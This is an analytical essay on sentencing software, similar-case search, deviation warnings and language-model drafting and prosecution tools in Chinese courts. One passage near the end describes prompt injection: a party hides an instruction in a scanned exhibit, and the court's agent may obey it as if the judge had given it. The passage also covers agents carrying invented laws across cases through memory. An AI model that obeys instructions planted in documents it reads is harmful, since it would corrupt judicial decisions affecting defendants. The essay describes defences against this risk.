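Peng's study shows how the weights work on a small scale. She collected 999 theft judgments from 2015 in Guangzhou's district courts and fitted an equation to the prison terms of 852 defendants. Part of it reads:

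ln(months) = 0.492 + 0.202 × ln(yuan stolen) + 0.292 × (repeat offender) + 0.225 × (theft from a home) + …

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and each item in brackets is 1 if the fact is present and 0 if not. The equation gives about ten months for an ordinary theft of 8,000 yuan and a little over 13 months if the defendant is a repeat offender. The guideline method gave nine months for the same ordinary theft and would give a repeat offender between 9.9 and 12.6 months. Peng left out defendants who received criminal detention, a shorter form of custody, which probably raises the equation's figures somewhat.

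Those results are close, but the two methods differ more when the thief makes amends. The guidelines Peng tested set maximum reductions of between 20 and 40% for returning property, paying compensation or obtaining the victim's forgiveness. In her equation, these together reduced the sentence by about 5%, too little to distinguish from no effect. A rule-based calculator could therefore take months off the sentence of a thief who repaid his victim, while a program trained on these judgments would take off almost nothing.

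Peng suggests that judges had little room to be lenient, because most sentences started close to the six-month minimum for imprisonment. The judges she interviewed also said they often estimated the final sentence first, then worked backwards through the official steps to justify it or skipped the steps altogether. Any program trained on such judgments learns those estimates, even if the guideline percentages appear in the reasoning.

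There is a similar gap between rule and practice in plea leniency, which the state introduced to reward defendants for cooperating. Wang Fang and colleagues analysed 177,161 first-instance judgments for intentional injury that caused minor harm and found that plea leniency reduced sentences only slightly, by about as much as an ordinary confession. A program trained on such judgments would reproduce this small discount.

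The argument for learning from past judgments is that no rulebook covers every combination of facts. Bai Jianjun (2016), in *基于法官集体经验的量刑预测研究*, studied more than 140,000 criminal traffic accident cases. By his count, the statutory factors could combine in more than 200,000 ways, and over 8,000 combinations occurred in his sample. The law specified how to treat flight from the scene or surrender to the police, but seldom how to sentence a driver who had fled, surrendered later and was mainly but not fully to blame. Bai proposed using the collective experience of judges to fill this gap.

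Learning from past judgments matters even more for offences outside the sentencing guidelines, but there may be few judgments to learn from. In *斡旋受贿精准量刑建议数字化的显示偏好理论面相*, Xie Chengtao and colleagues (2024) used 293 judgments on a form of bribery in which an official uses his position to get favours from other officials. They found no generally accepted sentencing rules for very large bribes. Their model suggested that judges gave the same circumstance different weight depending on the size of the bribe, a difference that a fixed percentage for each circumstance would miss.

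Peng's listed factors explained about 54% of the variation in prison terms for theft, and the amount stolen alone explained 36%. The factors explained only 35% of the variation in fines, partly because judges considered what the defendant could pay. Bai reported that the "certainty" of sentences was 30.5% at first. It rose to 51.1% when he narrowed the discretion attached to each factor, and to 73.4% when he also limited how widely the cases in the sample varied. The highest figure therefore applies to cases that vary less than those a court would meet, and it is ten years old. Neither study measured the accuracy of a program that courts now use.

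Averaging over many judges removes some arbitrary differences in sentencing. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, examined almost 50,000 judgments from Beijing and found that the judge's identity explained 5 to 11% of the variation in sentences, depending on the offence. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern, so a prediction based on all of them would be less affected by the few who did not.

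The software would not remove a prejudice that most judges share. Hu Changming, Ma Tiefeng and Zhao Xun (2023), in *量刑确定性的实证研究*, found that theft sentences depended on the defendant's social status and the judge's background as well as on legal factors. The makers of Little Judge Bao say they program only factors from the official guidelines and leave out gender and social status. This prevents the program from using status directly. But if judges have punished low-status defendants more severely, and those defendants commit certain kinds of theft more often, the program's weight for those kinds of theft can still reflect the harsher treatment.

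Cai Xilei (2023), in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案*, proposes using the guidelines as the basis and information on past sentences as a supplement. This makes sense if the judge can see both. When the rules allow a 30% reduction for compensation but courts in practice give 5%, the judge needs to know about the difference, which a single recommended sentence hides.

### Unlisted facts, varied wording and conflicting results

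Shi argues that software will miss facts that are not on its list, and cites the balloon-stall case of Zhao Chunhua, whose harmless purpose did not count in her favour. Shi adds that a human judge could easily avoid such a result.

The case does not support that last claim, since human judges imposed the sentence before these tools were in ordinary use. It also isn't good evidence against the guidelines' arithmetic, because illegal possession of guns was not among the 15 offences that Roberts and Pei list for the 2014 guidelines. But the case can illustrate how a decision goes wrong when it is based only on the facts that the law names.

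A calculator could repeat that mistake. A user who selected gun possession and the number of guns would get a term suited to someone who kept real weapons. A system trained on past cases would probably do no better, because most of the defendants in them would have been nothing like a woman with a balloon stall. The judge may change the percentages or ignore the result, but he would have to notice the problem himself, because nothing on the screen would alert him to it.

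This objection matters most in unusual cases. In a routine drunk-driving case, the guidelines have already settled most of the value judgments, though Shi may be right that cases without any are rare. Someone has to recognise the unusual cases whether or not the court uses software.

Wording can cause problems for programs that read case files. Shi points out that one judgment may use the standard term for a confession, 坦白, while another says the defendant voluntarily made incriminating statements. Written Chinese also has no spaces between words, so a program can join the end of one word to the start of the next and find a term the judge never used. Judges have complained about irrelevant results.

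Rule-based calculators largely avoid this difficulty because a person selects the facts. Language models have also made it less serious since Shi wrote, because they can recognise when two phrases mean the same thing. Telling apart legal categories that sound alike is harder. A suspect who goes to the police and admits the crime has surrendered, while one who admits it after arrest has only confessed. On a base sentence of 60 months, the maximum discount is 24 months for surrender and 12 for confession, so mistaking surrender for confession could add a year to the defendant's sentence.

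Judges can catch such mistakes if they can see what the program extracted. The Shanghai High People's Court's procurement specification for the second phase of its "digital court" project requires software that lets judges edit the elements extracted from a case and view the extraction rules. This requirement covers case assistance in general, not only sentencing. It would help most when judges have time to compare the extracted elements with the case file.

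Shi also mentions reports that systems in different provinces gave conflicting results for the same case. Some of this variation is lawful, because provinces have their own sentencing guidelines and set different monetary thresholds for economic crimes, based partly on local incomes. Stealing the same amount can therefore be a more serious crime in a poor province than in a rich one, and a program that didn't account for this would apply the wrong rules.

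Two programs that apply the same local rules could still recommend different sentences for Peng's theft of 8,000 yuan, such as seven and nine months, because their developers combined the steps differently. To find such errors, a court could run identical facts through both programs under one province's rules. Shi recommends a similar check by a committee under the SPC, which would review the algorithms and test them on model cases. A single national program would prevent these disagreements, but any mistake in it would affect every court.

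### When an accurate prediction is still unjust

Wang Yijue argues that a precise prediction of what courts will do does not establish what they ought to do. Her objection would remain even if the software read every file correctly and predicted every sentence. Procedural safeguards, such as disclosing the algorithm, cannot answer it, because the dispute is about the purpose of punishment.

She calls the ideal sentence for an offence Ω. Judges' actual sentences are spread around a value, μ. An algorithm trained on those sentences narrows the spread around μ, which improves consistency. But if μ differs from Ω, the more precise result may be further from the ideal.

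Suppose the just sentence for an offence is 24 months, and judges give anything from 20 to 52, with 36 in the middle, so some defendants get roughly what they deserve. The judges then start using software that leads them to stay between 34 and 38 months. Sentences become much more equal, but every defendant now serves at least ten months too long.

The example also shows a limit to the argument, because the software has eliminated sentences of 50 months as well as those of 24. If sentences are spread evenly across each range, the average error falls from 12.5 months to 12, so defendants as a group are no worse off. But all the errors now go in the same direction. The milder sentences that might have led someone to question the usual level have disappeared, and the close agreement among judges may look like proof that the level is right.

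Wang Yijue distinguishes two kinds of proportionality. One concerns the right amount of punishment for a particular crime, and the other concerns the ranking of different crimes by seriousness. Software may help courts treat similar thefts alike, but it can also repeat a mistaken ranking, for instance if courts have long punished theft too harshly compared with fraud.

She proposes replacing "descriptive" algorithms, which average past practice, with "normative" ones, whose weights follow from a theory of punishment. Her example is England after the unrest of 2011, when courts imposed severe sentences to deter others. A program that treated those sentences as normal would apply the same severity to later cases, after the emergency had passed. In her view, even a newer system built on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model designed for step-by-step reasoning, would have this problem because it would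 rest on a statistical summary of past judgments.

The current formula mixes facts about blame, such as the harm done, with facts relevant to preventing future crime, such as a criminal record. In a normative algorithm, Wang Yijue would first work out how much punishment the offence deserves and only then adjust it for prevention. Zhou Guangquan (2020), in *量刑的实践及其未来走向*, takes a similar view. He criticises courts that keep adding time for aggravating factors without a ceiling based on blame, and says that neither the precision of prosecutors' recommendations nor their adoption rate shows that a sentence is correct.

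The order can change the result. In Peng's theft example, a repeat offender with a base sentence of nine months could get up to 12.6 months under the guidelines. If blame set a strict ceiling and a criminal record counted only towards prevention, he could get no more than nine months. Wang Yijue would not impose that ceiling immediately, because China has no fully developed system of separate measures for dangerous offenders, and courts use longer sentences partly to deal with them. For now, she would let software calculate the deserved part of the sentence and let the judge assess dangerousness.

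The weak point in her proposal is the value of Ω. She wants to find it by researching what people in a community agree offenders deserve. She expects them to agree fairly easily on how the core crimes rank, but a ranking does not determine how many months each crime should carry. For that she has to fix the top of the scale at the most severe punishment the society accepts, so the algorithm would recommend harsh sentences in a country with harsh penalties, even if every crime were ranked correctly.

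## How do similar-case search and deviation warnings bear on a judge?

A judge can easily ignore the old cases that a similar-case search lists, but a deviation warning is harder to ignore because it may also reach the people who assess the judge's work.

### From a case file to a ranked list

A search begins with a description of the pending case, which either the judge writes or a program extracts from the file. One court in Xinjiang offers both options, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. On the court's desktop site, the judge chooses the keywords, how to combine them and which part of a judgment to search. Its mobile app extracts key information from a document and displays it as tags, and the judge selects the relevant ones.

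The program then ranks past judgments by how closely they match. A widely used formula, BM25, compares the words. In simplified form:

score of a judgment = sum, over each word in the description, of (rarity of the word × its frequency in the judgment, adjusted for length)

In a BM25 search, "defendant" adds almost nothing to a document's score because it appears in almost every criminal judgment, while a rare word such as "balloon" adds a lot. *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a research collection in which BM25 had picked 30 candidates for each case from more than 55,000 documents. The choice of cases matters because law students in the paper's experiment who saw harsher past sentences proposed harsher ones.

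Two judgments can share most of their words and still differ on the one fact that determines the punishment. Neural networks can compare meanings as well as words, but they may make it harder for a judge to see why a particular case ranked first. In *类案检索技术研究综述*, a review of the technology, Xie Yongfeng, Yin Hua and Qiao Dan (2024) found that most platforms were at an early stage and that a lack of stable, explainable algorithms was holding them back.

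The software is nonetheless widespread. By the end of 2021, 3,256 courts had systems that offered similar cases automatically, according to figures that Fan Chuanming (2024), a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, cites in *被敞视的法官*. This is a count of courts with the function, so it doesn't show how many judges use it.

### When a judge must search

The SPC's main rules on the subject are the Guiding Opinions that took effect, on a trial basis, on 31 July 2020. Laney Zhang (2020) summarises them for the Law Library of Congress in *China: Supreme People's Court Issues Guidance on Similar-Case Searches*. An earlier case counts as similar if it resembles the pending one in its basic facts, its main points of dispute or the legal questions it raises, and if the judgment has taken effect. A judge must search in four situations:

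1. Someone proposes to send the case to a meeting of the court's specialised judges or to its judicial committee.
2. The rule for deciding such a case is unclear, or courts have not yet settled on one.
3. The court's president or the head of a division orders a search as part of supervising the judge.
4. Other relevant circumstances call for one.

The last item is open-ended, but the list leaves out most routine sentencing. A judge with an ordinary theft case and clear guidelines does not have to search for similar cases unless a superior tells him to. China Justice Observer's *When Should Chinese Judges Retrieve Similar Cases?* (2020) explains that judges do not have time to search in every case.

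When a judge must search for similar cases, he goes through the sources in a fixed order and may stop once he finds one. He gives priority to cases from the last three years, except among guiding cases. China Justice Observer reports that two SPC judges, Liu Shude and Hu Jixian, have graded how strongly each source binds him.

| Order | Where the judge looks | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guiding cases issued by the SPC | Open: he should follow them unless they conflict with later law |
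| 2 | The SPC's typical cases and its own judgments | Strong but implicit |
| 3 | Reference cases and judgments of the province's high court | Strong but implicit |
| 4 | Judgments of the next higher court and of his own court | Weak and implicit |

Formally, the judge must consider the cases in the lower three rows but doesn't have to follow them. But a higher court can overturn him on appeal, so he has good reason to follow its past judgments. The search order also doesn't extend to courts in other provinces. In *司法正义的区差规律*, Jiang Guohua and Sun Qiwei (2024) take this as a sign that the SPC accepts regional differences in judgments. Searching can therefore make sentences more alike within Jiangsu without narrowing the gap between Jiangsu and Yunnan.

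The judge must record, in the trial report or a separate search report, which platform he searched, how he searched it and what he did with the results. Trial reports are confidential (Supreme People's Court Monitor, *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search*, 2020), so neither the defendant nor his lawyer can check whether the judge searched well.

The parties can submit similar cases of their own. If they cite a guiding case, the court must state in its judgment whether it followed the case and why. It can respond to any other case more informally, for instance by explaining its view at the hearing. Han Xiao'an (2024), who works at a court in Suzhou, writes in *法官回应类案的程序与方法* that parties mostly submit non-guiding cases, and that the rules set no procedure for dealing with them. He proposes that the parties debate whether a cited case is similar, and that the judge then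 respond in the written judgment.

The SPC widened the duty in 2024, when it opened the People's Court Case Database, a collection of edited cases that the court has approved. The database is separate from China Judgments Online, which holds the original decisions. Finder (2024), in *Update on the People's Court Case Database*, counted 4,338 cases. The SPC's own research office, in *人民法院案例库若干重要问题解读* (2024), says that courts at every level should search the database when they hear cases and should refer to similar entries. Finder reads the rules more narrowly, to mean that judges must search the database only when they are already required to do a similar-case search. On either reading, the duty is to search a small collection of edited cases and does not require a judge to consult an AI system.

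A judge does not have to adopt what he finds in a similar-case search. Zhu Chenyang and Hong Dongying (2024) argue in *长三角区域司法案件类案检索机制的实践路径* that the word "should" in the search rules applies to starting the search, not to accepting its result. But according to Finder, a judge's use of the database counts in his performance evaluation, so he has a reason to search even when he expects to learn nothing.

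### Irrelevant cases and indifferent judges

Judges who used the early systems told Meng Yu and Guodong Du, the founders of China Justice Observer, that the cases the systems found were too unlike their own to be of much use. The two report in The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* that experienced judges saw no need for such systems, while newer judges were willing to learn from them. Judges most wanted software that would write the judgment.

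Those complaints date from 2019, and newer software may do better. The Case Database has different problems. Finder asked a few experienced judges in major cities about it, though she calls the sample unscientific. All of them said they would consult the database, because the rules require it and it helps when a similar case turns up. Several said it held too few cases in any one area of law for comparison. One judge found the summaries too abstract, with too many facts missing, and could not easily trace the original judgments because the editors had removed the parties' names and case numbers. Sentencing often depends on the kind of facts missing from the summaries, such as how soon the defendant paid compensation.

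The evidence that judges ignore the tools is indirect. Wang and colleagues mention earlier surveys in which most Chinese judges said past cases played only a marginal role in their decisions, though some relied on them heavily. Zhu and Hong warn that strict and cumbersome rules could turn the search into a formality. The search report may not show whether the judge had already decided the case before searching.

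In *从经验理性到数字理性* (2024), Xiao Kai and colleagues at the Hongkou District court in Shanghai list weaknesses in the systems that show judges similar cases inside their case software, including poor data and uncertainty about how to cite the results. In response, they recommend better data, better search and a system of deviation warnings.

### The Jiangsu platform

Jiangsu already had such a system. Its high court built it with the law school of Southeast University in Nanjing. By July 2018, when it won a national award for smart court projects, many local courts in the province were using it, according to Southeast University's *The Achievements of Big Data Base in Law School have been Voted*. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice lists five modules: similar cases, legal references, help with sentencing, error correction and the deviation warning. The warning works in four steps:

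1. The platform reads the materials in the case file.
2. It predicts a sentence from them.
3. It compares the prediction with the judge's sentence and calculates a deviation ratio.
4. It issues a warning if the ratio is above a fixed threshold.

The Oxford overview gives neither the formula nor the threshold. The simplest version would be:

deviation ratio = difference between the judge's sentence and the prediction ÷ prediction

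In an invented example, the warning threshold is 30%. The platform predicts a sentence of 20 months and the judge drafts one of 30 months. The 10-month difference is 50% of the prediction, so a warning appears. If the judge had drafted 25 months, the difference would have been 25% and no warning would have appeared.

With a formula like this one, the same threshold allows a larger difference in months when the predicted sentence is longer. A judge who gives eight months instead of a predicted six deviates from the prediction by 33%, which triggers a warning over a two-month difference. But giving 150 months instead of a predicted 120 is a deviation of only 25%, so no warning appears, even though the defendant will spend an extra two and a half years in prison.

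The ratio also does not show whether the judge or the program is wrong. Suppose the defendant surrendered to the police, but the program missed this and predicted 20 months. A judge who correctly takes the surrender into account and gives 12 months gets a warning, while a judge who also overlooks it and gives 20 months does not.

Zhou and colleagues (2023) face the same difficulty with a similar method in *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*. They trained a neural network on 460,486 records from China Judgments Online and looked for cases in which its prediction was far from the real sentence. Deviations were most common in making or selling obscene material for profit, harbouring offenders, and misappropriating funds. Judges may be inconsistent in these cases, or the judgments may leave out facts that the model needed. The researchers had legal experts check two of the flagged cases, which is too few to tell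 how often a flag is right.

Wu Yuhao's study of Beijing judgments suggests a more reliable use of the same comparison. A few judges departed markedly from their colleagues, and Wu would concentrate on those who did so for several different offences. One unusual sentence may have a good explanation that the data do not contain, but if a judge is consistently harsh on thieves, robbers and careless drivers, the judge's own habits are probably the reason.

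### Who receives the warning

Accounts of the Jiangsu platform do not say who sees its warnings. On other systems, both the judge and his superiors may see such warnings. *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* (Papagianneas and Junius, 2023) reports that Faxin, the SPC's national research platform, warns the judge when his decision is too far from the average in similar cases, and that it also works as a monitoring device for court leaders. The Diplomat describes local systems, used mainly for criminal sentences, that automatically alert the judge's superiors. Fan likewise says the alerts make it easier for court presidents and division heads to supervise.

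Under SPC policy, if a judge's decision conflicts with a similar one from his own court or a higher court, the president and the division head should begin supervision. They can order a search for similar cases, or refer the case to the specialised judges or, in some circumstances, the judicial committee for discussion. A warning has no direct effect on the sentence, but it can lead to a discussion that changes it.

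This supervision replaced a more direct kind, in which judges needed a superior's approval before they could issue a judgment. That requirement made it easy for others to interfere, and the SPC abolished it in its reforms of the 2010s under the slogan that whoever hears the case should decide it and answer for it. Some courts that dropped approval early then found their judges' decisions diverging, and the SPC used similar-case search and warnings as a substitute for approval. Yang Wanming's speech at the Fourth China-Singapore Legal and Judicial Roundtable (2021) lists both among the SPC's measures for unifying standards.

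Reforms that began in 2023 have partly restored the older kind of supervision, in which court leaders read and check draft judgments. In another article, *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因*, Fan regards this as a new form of the same logic of supervision. A judge may now get a warning from the software and also have a superior check the draft.

Fan compares the judge's position to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. Court leaders use the same online system as the judge and can open his files at any time. The system issues no warning while his sentences stay within the expected range. Because his promotion, bonus and liability for mistakes depend on his record, it is safest for him to give the expected sentence before any warning appears. The argument is plausible, but Fan bases it on policy documents and theory, without measuring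 how judges behave. If Fan is right, the number of warnings would be a poor measure of their influence, since a very effective system would issue hardly any.

In *论数字法院*, Jia Yu (2024), then president of the Shanghai High People's Court, defends continuous quality checks and risk warnings but insists that the judge must remain the decision-maker. The specification for Shanghai's digital supervision system calls for a move from correcting errors afterwards to preventing them. A warning can prevent an error only if it arrives while the judge can still change his mind, which is also when it can put the most pressure on him.

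### "Algorithm-watching-person"

Drawing on fieldwork and documents, the New York University legal scholar Jiajun Luo found in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) that judges must justify a deviation to court leaders before they can proceed, and that some platforms automatically propose a correction. One provincial high court described the change in oversight as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". In Luo's view, this creates a presumption against independent reasoning, with judges starting from the recommended outcome and then looking for precedents to support it.

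Judges at one court in Jiangsu used the phrase "multiple-choice justice" to describe a platform that drafts whole judgments from templates and leaves little room for their own views. They were not describing the province's deviation warnings, so the phrase is weak evidence of how judges experience those warnings.

Luo does not say how many interviews or courts the study covered or how judges were chosen, so the findings show that some courts work this way, but not how many. The burden on a judge also depends on how leaders treat his explanation. If they accept a two-line note, he loses a few minutes, but if they usually send the draft back, the predicted sentence is nearly binding. Luo does not report how often either happens.

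### Fair by whose standard?

This supervision is meant to reduce both corruption and the unequal sentences that judges gave when nobody compared them. In the official documents that Papagianneas and Junius studied, courts blame corruption mainly on improper interference, which they attribute to vague rules about who may supervise whom. A shared platform records what everyone does, including the supervisors. In Yibin, a city in Sichuan, the software flags certain incoming cases by keyword, requires senior judges to review them and logs whether they do.

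A deviation warning should make it harder for a judge to sell a very light sentence, because he would have to explain it. It is less effective against a corrupt judge who is careful. He could keep the sentence just inside the threshold, or falsely record that the defendant turned himself in, which would also lower the sentence the tool predicts.

Scholars abroad have been more worried about the effect on judges. In *Automating Fairness* (2021), Stern, Liebman and colleagues found that Chinese courts were using automated analysis to monitor judges and standardise decisions, although the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested. They warned that this could diminish judicial authority, and doubted that standardised decisions are the same as fair ones.

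Papagianneas and Junius reply that such critics treat tighter control over judges as an unfortunate side effect when it may be the aim. They argue that the critics apply a Western idea of fairness, in which procedures protect individuals and people may disagree about what is fair. In the official Chinese idea, the Communist Party decides what is fair, and procedures serve larger goals such as social stability and the Party's legitimacy. Consistent procedures and close oversight then make justice fairer by definition, because they help the Party correct judges who go wrong. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) similarly argue that "fairness" and "bias" appear in AI rules for courts in both Chinese and common law systems but mean different things.

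Papagianneas and Junius are persuasive about why the state wants these tools. Their evidence is policy documents, court rules and official case studies, and they say they did not examine how smart courts work in practice. They also acknowledge that Chinese judges, scholars and litigants differ in their ideas of fairness. Fan, writing in a Chinese law journal, objects to much the same thing as Stern and colleagues. He wants judges to reach consistent results by reasoning about the purpose of the law, and thinks pressure from appraisals produces only formal uniformity.

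The complaint about untested algorithms holds even without a Western idea of fairness, because a court president who wants to find corrupt or careless judges needs warnings that pick them out. If the program often misreads files, he will spend his time questioning judges who were right, and the warnings will miss any judge who makes the same mistake as the program. One risk Stern and colleagues list is new blind spots in the state's view of its own officials.

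## What do language models now do in Chinese courts?

A deviation warning comes after a judge has drafted the defendant's sentence, but in Shenzhen, a city of 18 million people next to Hong Kong, a language model now helps write the judgment. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, which supervises the city's district courts, began using the system for civil and commercial cases on 28 June 2024 and later extended it to administrative and criminal cases. The system now covers more than 90% of case types in these fields, according to Wu Lingshan's *从辅助办案到数智原生* (2026), a newspaper report on the court's September 2026 white paper.

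### Eleven judges and two trillion characters

The court began the project in 2023 with a Chinese AI company. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, who spoke to about twenty judges and developers between July and November 2024. He described the system to the business news outlet 第一财经 in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). Liu has also helped write guidelines for the court, so he is not a complete outsider.

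The developers started with a Chinese language model that was among the best of its time and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on legal texts. These included all the laws and administrative regulations in force, the SPC's interpretations of them, legal books and articles, questions and answers from an online service for judges, and judgments from China Judgments Online and the People's Court Case Database. Liu puts the training data at launch at about two trillion Chinese characters. The model then had about as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The court has since replaced and added base models, so these figures describe only the first version.

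Eleven judges worked on the project full time. Liu compares them to product managers at a technology company, because they were both users and developers and had to make sure each function suited a judge's daily work. The team divided the handling of a case into five stages and 85 procedures and considered what a machine could take over in each. By the court's later count, 40 judges have taken part in development and more than 300 in testing.

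Language models sometimes invent laws that sound real. To limit this, the Shenzhen system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds the relevant provisions in an official legal database and adds them to the model's input before it writes. The judge can trace the draft's citations back to their source. Liu says that the model hardly ever gets statutes wrong with this method, and that many judges have told him the same. He adds that the program has less to look up because courts in China do not cite earlier judgments in their reasons. The SPC's guiding cases are an exception.

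Retrieval improves a draft's statement of the law more than its account of the facts, because a legal database contains nothing about whether a particular defendant surrendered or only confessed after his arrest.

### From filing to draft judgment

The system can contribute at each stage of a case:

1. When someone files a case, it checks the application against the filing requirements.
2. It reads the electronic file, extracts the parties, dates, sums of money and evidence, and builds an index. The court says that in some cases this cuts a day's reading to less than an hour.
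3. Before the hearing, it summarises the facts, identifies the disputed issues and suggests questions for the judge to ask. The court considers the questions most useful to inexperienced judges.
4. During the hearing, it can compare what people say and point out inconsistencies.
5. After the judge has reached a decision, it drafts the reasons and the rest of the judgment.

Shenzhen judge Fu Luqi gave an example of the fourth function in China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025). The system detected discrepancies between loan agreements, she asked further questions, and a long-running dispute ended after a single hearing.

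In 2026 the court added agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. A judge can ask a question about the case, and the agent works out what to look for and answers from the file. Some agents specialise in particular types of case, extracting the key elements and performing "legal calculation". Others track deadlines and, once the judge confirms, prepare procedural documents and archive closed files.

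Judges use the drafting function more than the help at hearings. By the end of August 2026 the system had helped to write 678,000 documents and assisted at 269,000 hearings. The document count was 160,000 in March 2025, according to a fact sheet by the research office of Hong Kong's legislature, *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025). These figures don't measure how much of a typical draft the judge kept.

Liu heard mixed opinions from judges. Many resisted the system at first but came to use it often. A senior judge who handles complicated company cases valued it because it retains details. Judges who spend their days on small loans had little interest, since those cases need hardly any reasoning, and one judge thought the system unhelpful in both very simple and very complex cases. Criminal judges may react like the small-loan judges, since most Chinese criminal cases are minor and end in a guilty plea,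 and a tool that drafts reasons saves little time when the reasons are short.

### Does the judge really decide first?

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a three-step pattern in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment. They expect this pattern to survive any advance in AI, because the judge remains accountable for the result. They suspect that it may amplify errors by reinforcing the judge's existing beliefs, though their experiment with real judges gave mixed results.

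Liu and Li's account probably describes civil cases, because the system handled only civil and commercial disputes when it started and Liu's first round of interviews ended five months later. In January 2025, China Daily reported that judges were using the system in 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases. The report did not mention criminal cases, but according to the Hong Kong fact sheet, the system covered them by May of that year.

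In official descriptions of the newer versions, the judge still determines the facts, the law and the outcome before the system drafts a matching judgment. But in a criminal case, the judge has usually seen the software's summary of the file and the prosecutor's sentencing recommendation before making his "initial" decision. The summary affects which facts he notices. If it leaves out that the defendant compensated the victim, the judge may never consider a lighter sentence, and the reasons drafted later will reflect that mistake. A program may also have influenced the sentence through the prosecutor's recommendation, even if the Shenzhen system never proposes a sentence.

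Written reasons also constrain prison terms less than they constrain most civil outcomes. A judge who rejects a claim for repayment has to explain why the debt does not exist, and a bad explanation may expose a bad decision. But a model asked to justify 30 months for a theft could use the same facts to justify 24 or 36 just as fluently. A drafting tool therefore makes it easier for judges to decide the prison term first and justify it afterwards, as some judges in Peng's theft study did.

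It is unclear whether Shenzhen's judges also use the system to calculate sentences. The descriptions of its criminal functions do not mention recommending prison terms, and "legal calculation" could refer to interest on a loan as easily as to percentages under the sentencing guidelines. Neither the Hong Kong fact sheet nor Wu Lingshan's report gives a separate number for criminal cases.

The court's own guidelines seem to forbid recommended sentences. The court wrote them with two research institutes and the University of Hong Kong's law faculty, and Liu was one of the two drafters. The *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026) tells developers to prevent agents from offering "judgment suggestions" or conclusions with one click, and to block users who ask for them. Under a strict reading, an agent could not do what Little Judge Bao does, though it could perhaps still do the arithmetic after the judge had chosen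 the starting point and every percentage. The guidelines are meant as a reference for judges and developers, and they set no penalty for a court that ignores them. The SPC's 2022 opinions on judicial AI likewise allow courts to use its output only for reference.

The guidelines also describe how the three steps could fail. A judge might skip the findings of fact and the legal reasoning and order an agent to "generate the judgment", or hand over the evidence without considering which parts of the work he must do himself. The drafters therefore want agents to stop at every key decision until a person confirms it. This would prevent a fully automatic judgment, but a hurried judge could still confirm each step without checking it.

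Parties' filings could also mislead the agent. A party could hide an instruction in a scanned exhibit, and the agent might obey it as if the judge had typed it. Parties may also cite invented laws or cases, which the agent could treat as real. An agent that remembers earlier sessions could carry such an error into other cases. For these reasons, the guidelines bar developers, as a rule, from feeding raw case documents to an agent and require a separate memory for each case. Extracting information from the documents first removes some hidden instructions, but it puts another program between the judge and the evidence.

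In June 2026 Liu told 第一财经 that AI could not yet judge the facts of a case, and that he expected the three-step pattern to last at least ten more years. He cited no test of the Shenzhen system to support the first claim. By then the system was already finding contradictions in evidence, which is part of judging facts, although deciding which witness to believe is harder.

Liu's other argument would hold even if the models became much better. Chinese law makes the judge responsible for the judgment, and Liu thinks people will always bear this responsibility. But this responsibility does not determine whether the judge or the machine proposes an answer first. A judge could adopt a machine's proposed sentence and remain fully responsible for it. The order of the three steps depends on how courts design the software and whether judges use it as intended.

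### DeepSeek in the prosecutor's office

Prosecutors have less reason to keep models out of sentencing, because their job includes proposing sentences. In February 2025, the procuratorate of Jinghai District in Tianjin installed a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on its own server and trained it on case data. Global Times' *DeepSeek empowers judicial administration system* (2025) reports that in dangerous driving cases, the system compares the current case with others in a database and produces a range for the sentence and the fine. The prosecutors say this helps them assess cases quickly.

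Dangerous driving is a sensible offence to start with because it is common, the facts are fairly uniform, and the usual maximum is six months' detention, so even a bad suggested sentencing range cannot be wrong by years. The Jinghai procuratorate has also built databases for fraud and contract fraud, where sentences vary much more. Global Times does not mention a sentencing function for those offences or report how often the suggested ranges matched the sentences courts later passed.

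A language model can produce a sentencing range by retrieving similar cases and listing the sentences those defendants received, which a prosecutor can check by opening the cases. It can also generate a number directly from patterns learned in training, then write an explanation that may have little to do with how it got the number. The description of the Jinghai system suggests that it uses the first method. Li Zonghui, a legal scholar in Nanjing, warned in the same article against relying too much on such systems in criminal cases, which require attention to individual circumstances.

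Other prosecutors use AI mainly for paperwork. In April 2025 the procuratorates of Anhui province introduced a system for reviewing case files, drafting documents, finding inconsistencies and suggesting relevant laws. Prosecutors had used it in thousands of criminal cases by that September, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The institute's overview does not list sentencing among the system's functions.

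### A national model and a national platform

On 15 November 2024 the SPC presented its own language model, the FaXin foundation model. Its publishing house, the People's Court Press, had developed the model as shared infrastructure for legal AI, according to Xinhua's *China unveils AI model to facilitate judicial work* (2024). The press had collected 320 million pieces of legal data for it, including judgments, cases and legal opinions, according to China Daily's *SPC launches AI-generated platform to help judges, public* (2024). The platform can extract the main points from large electronic files and generate text on request, and its developers plan to let the public ask it legal questions.

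Accounts differ on how this model relates to Shenzhen's. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that the first Shenzhen version was built on the SPC's model. Liu instead describes the foundation as a general Chinese model. Shenzhen's judges were also using their system almost five months before the SPC presented FaXin. The SPC may have shared an early version, or the connection may have come later. The difference matters to a court tracing an error, because a fault in a shared base model could appear in every system built on it.

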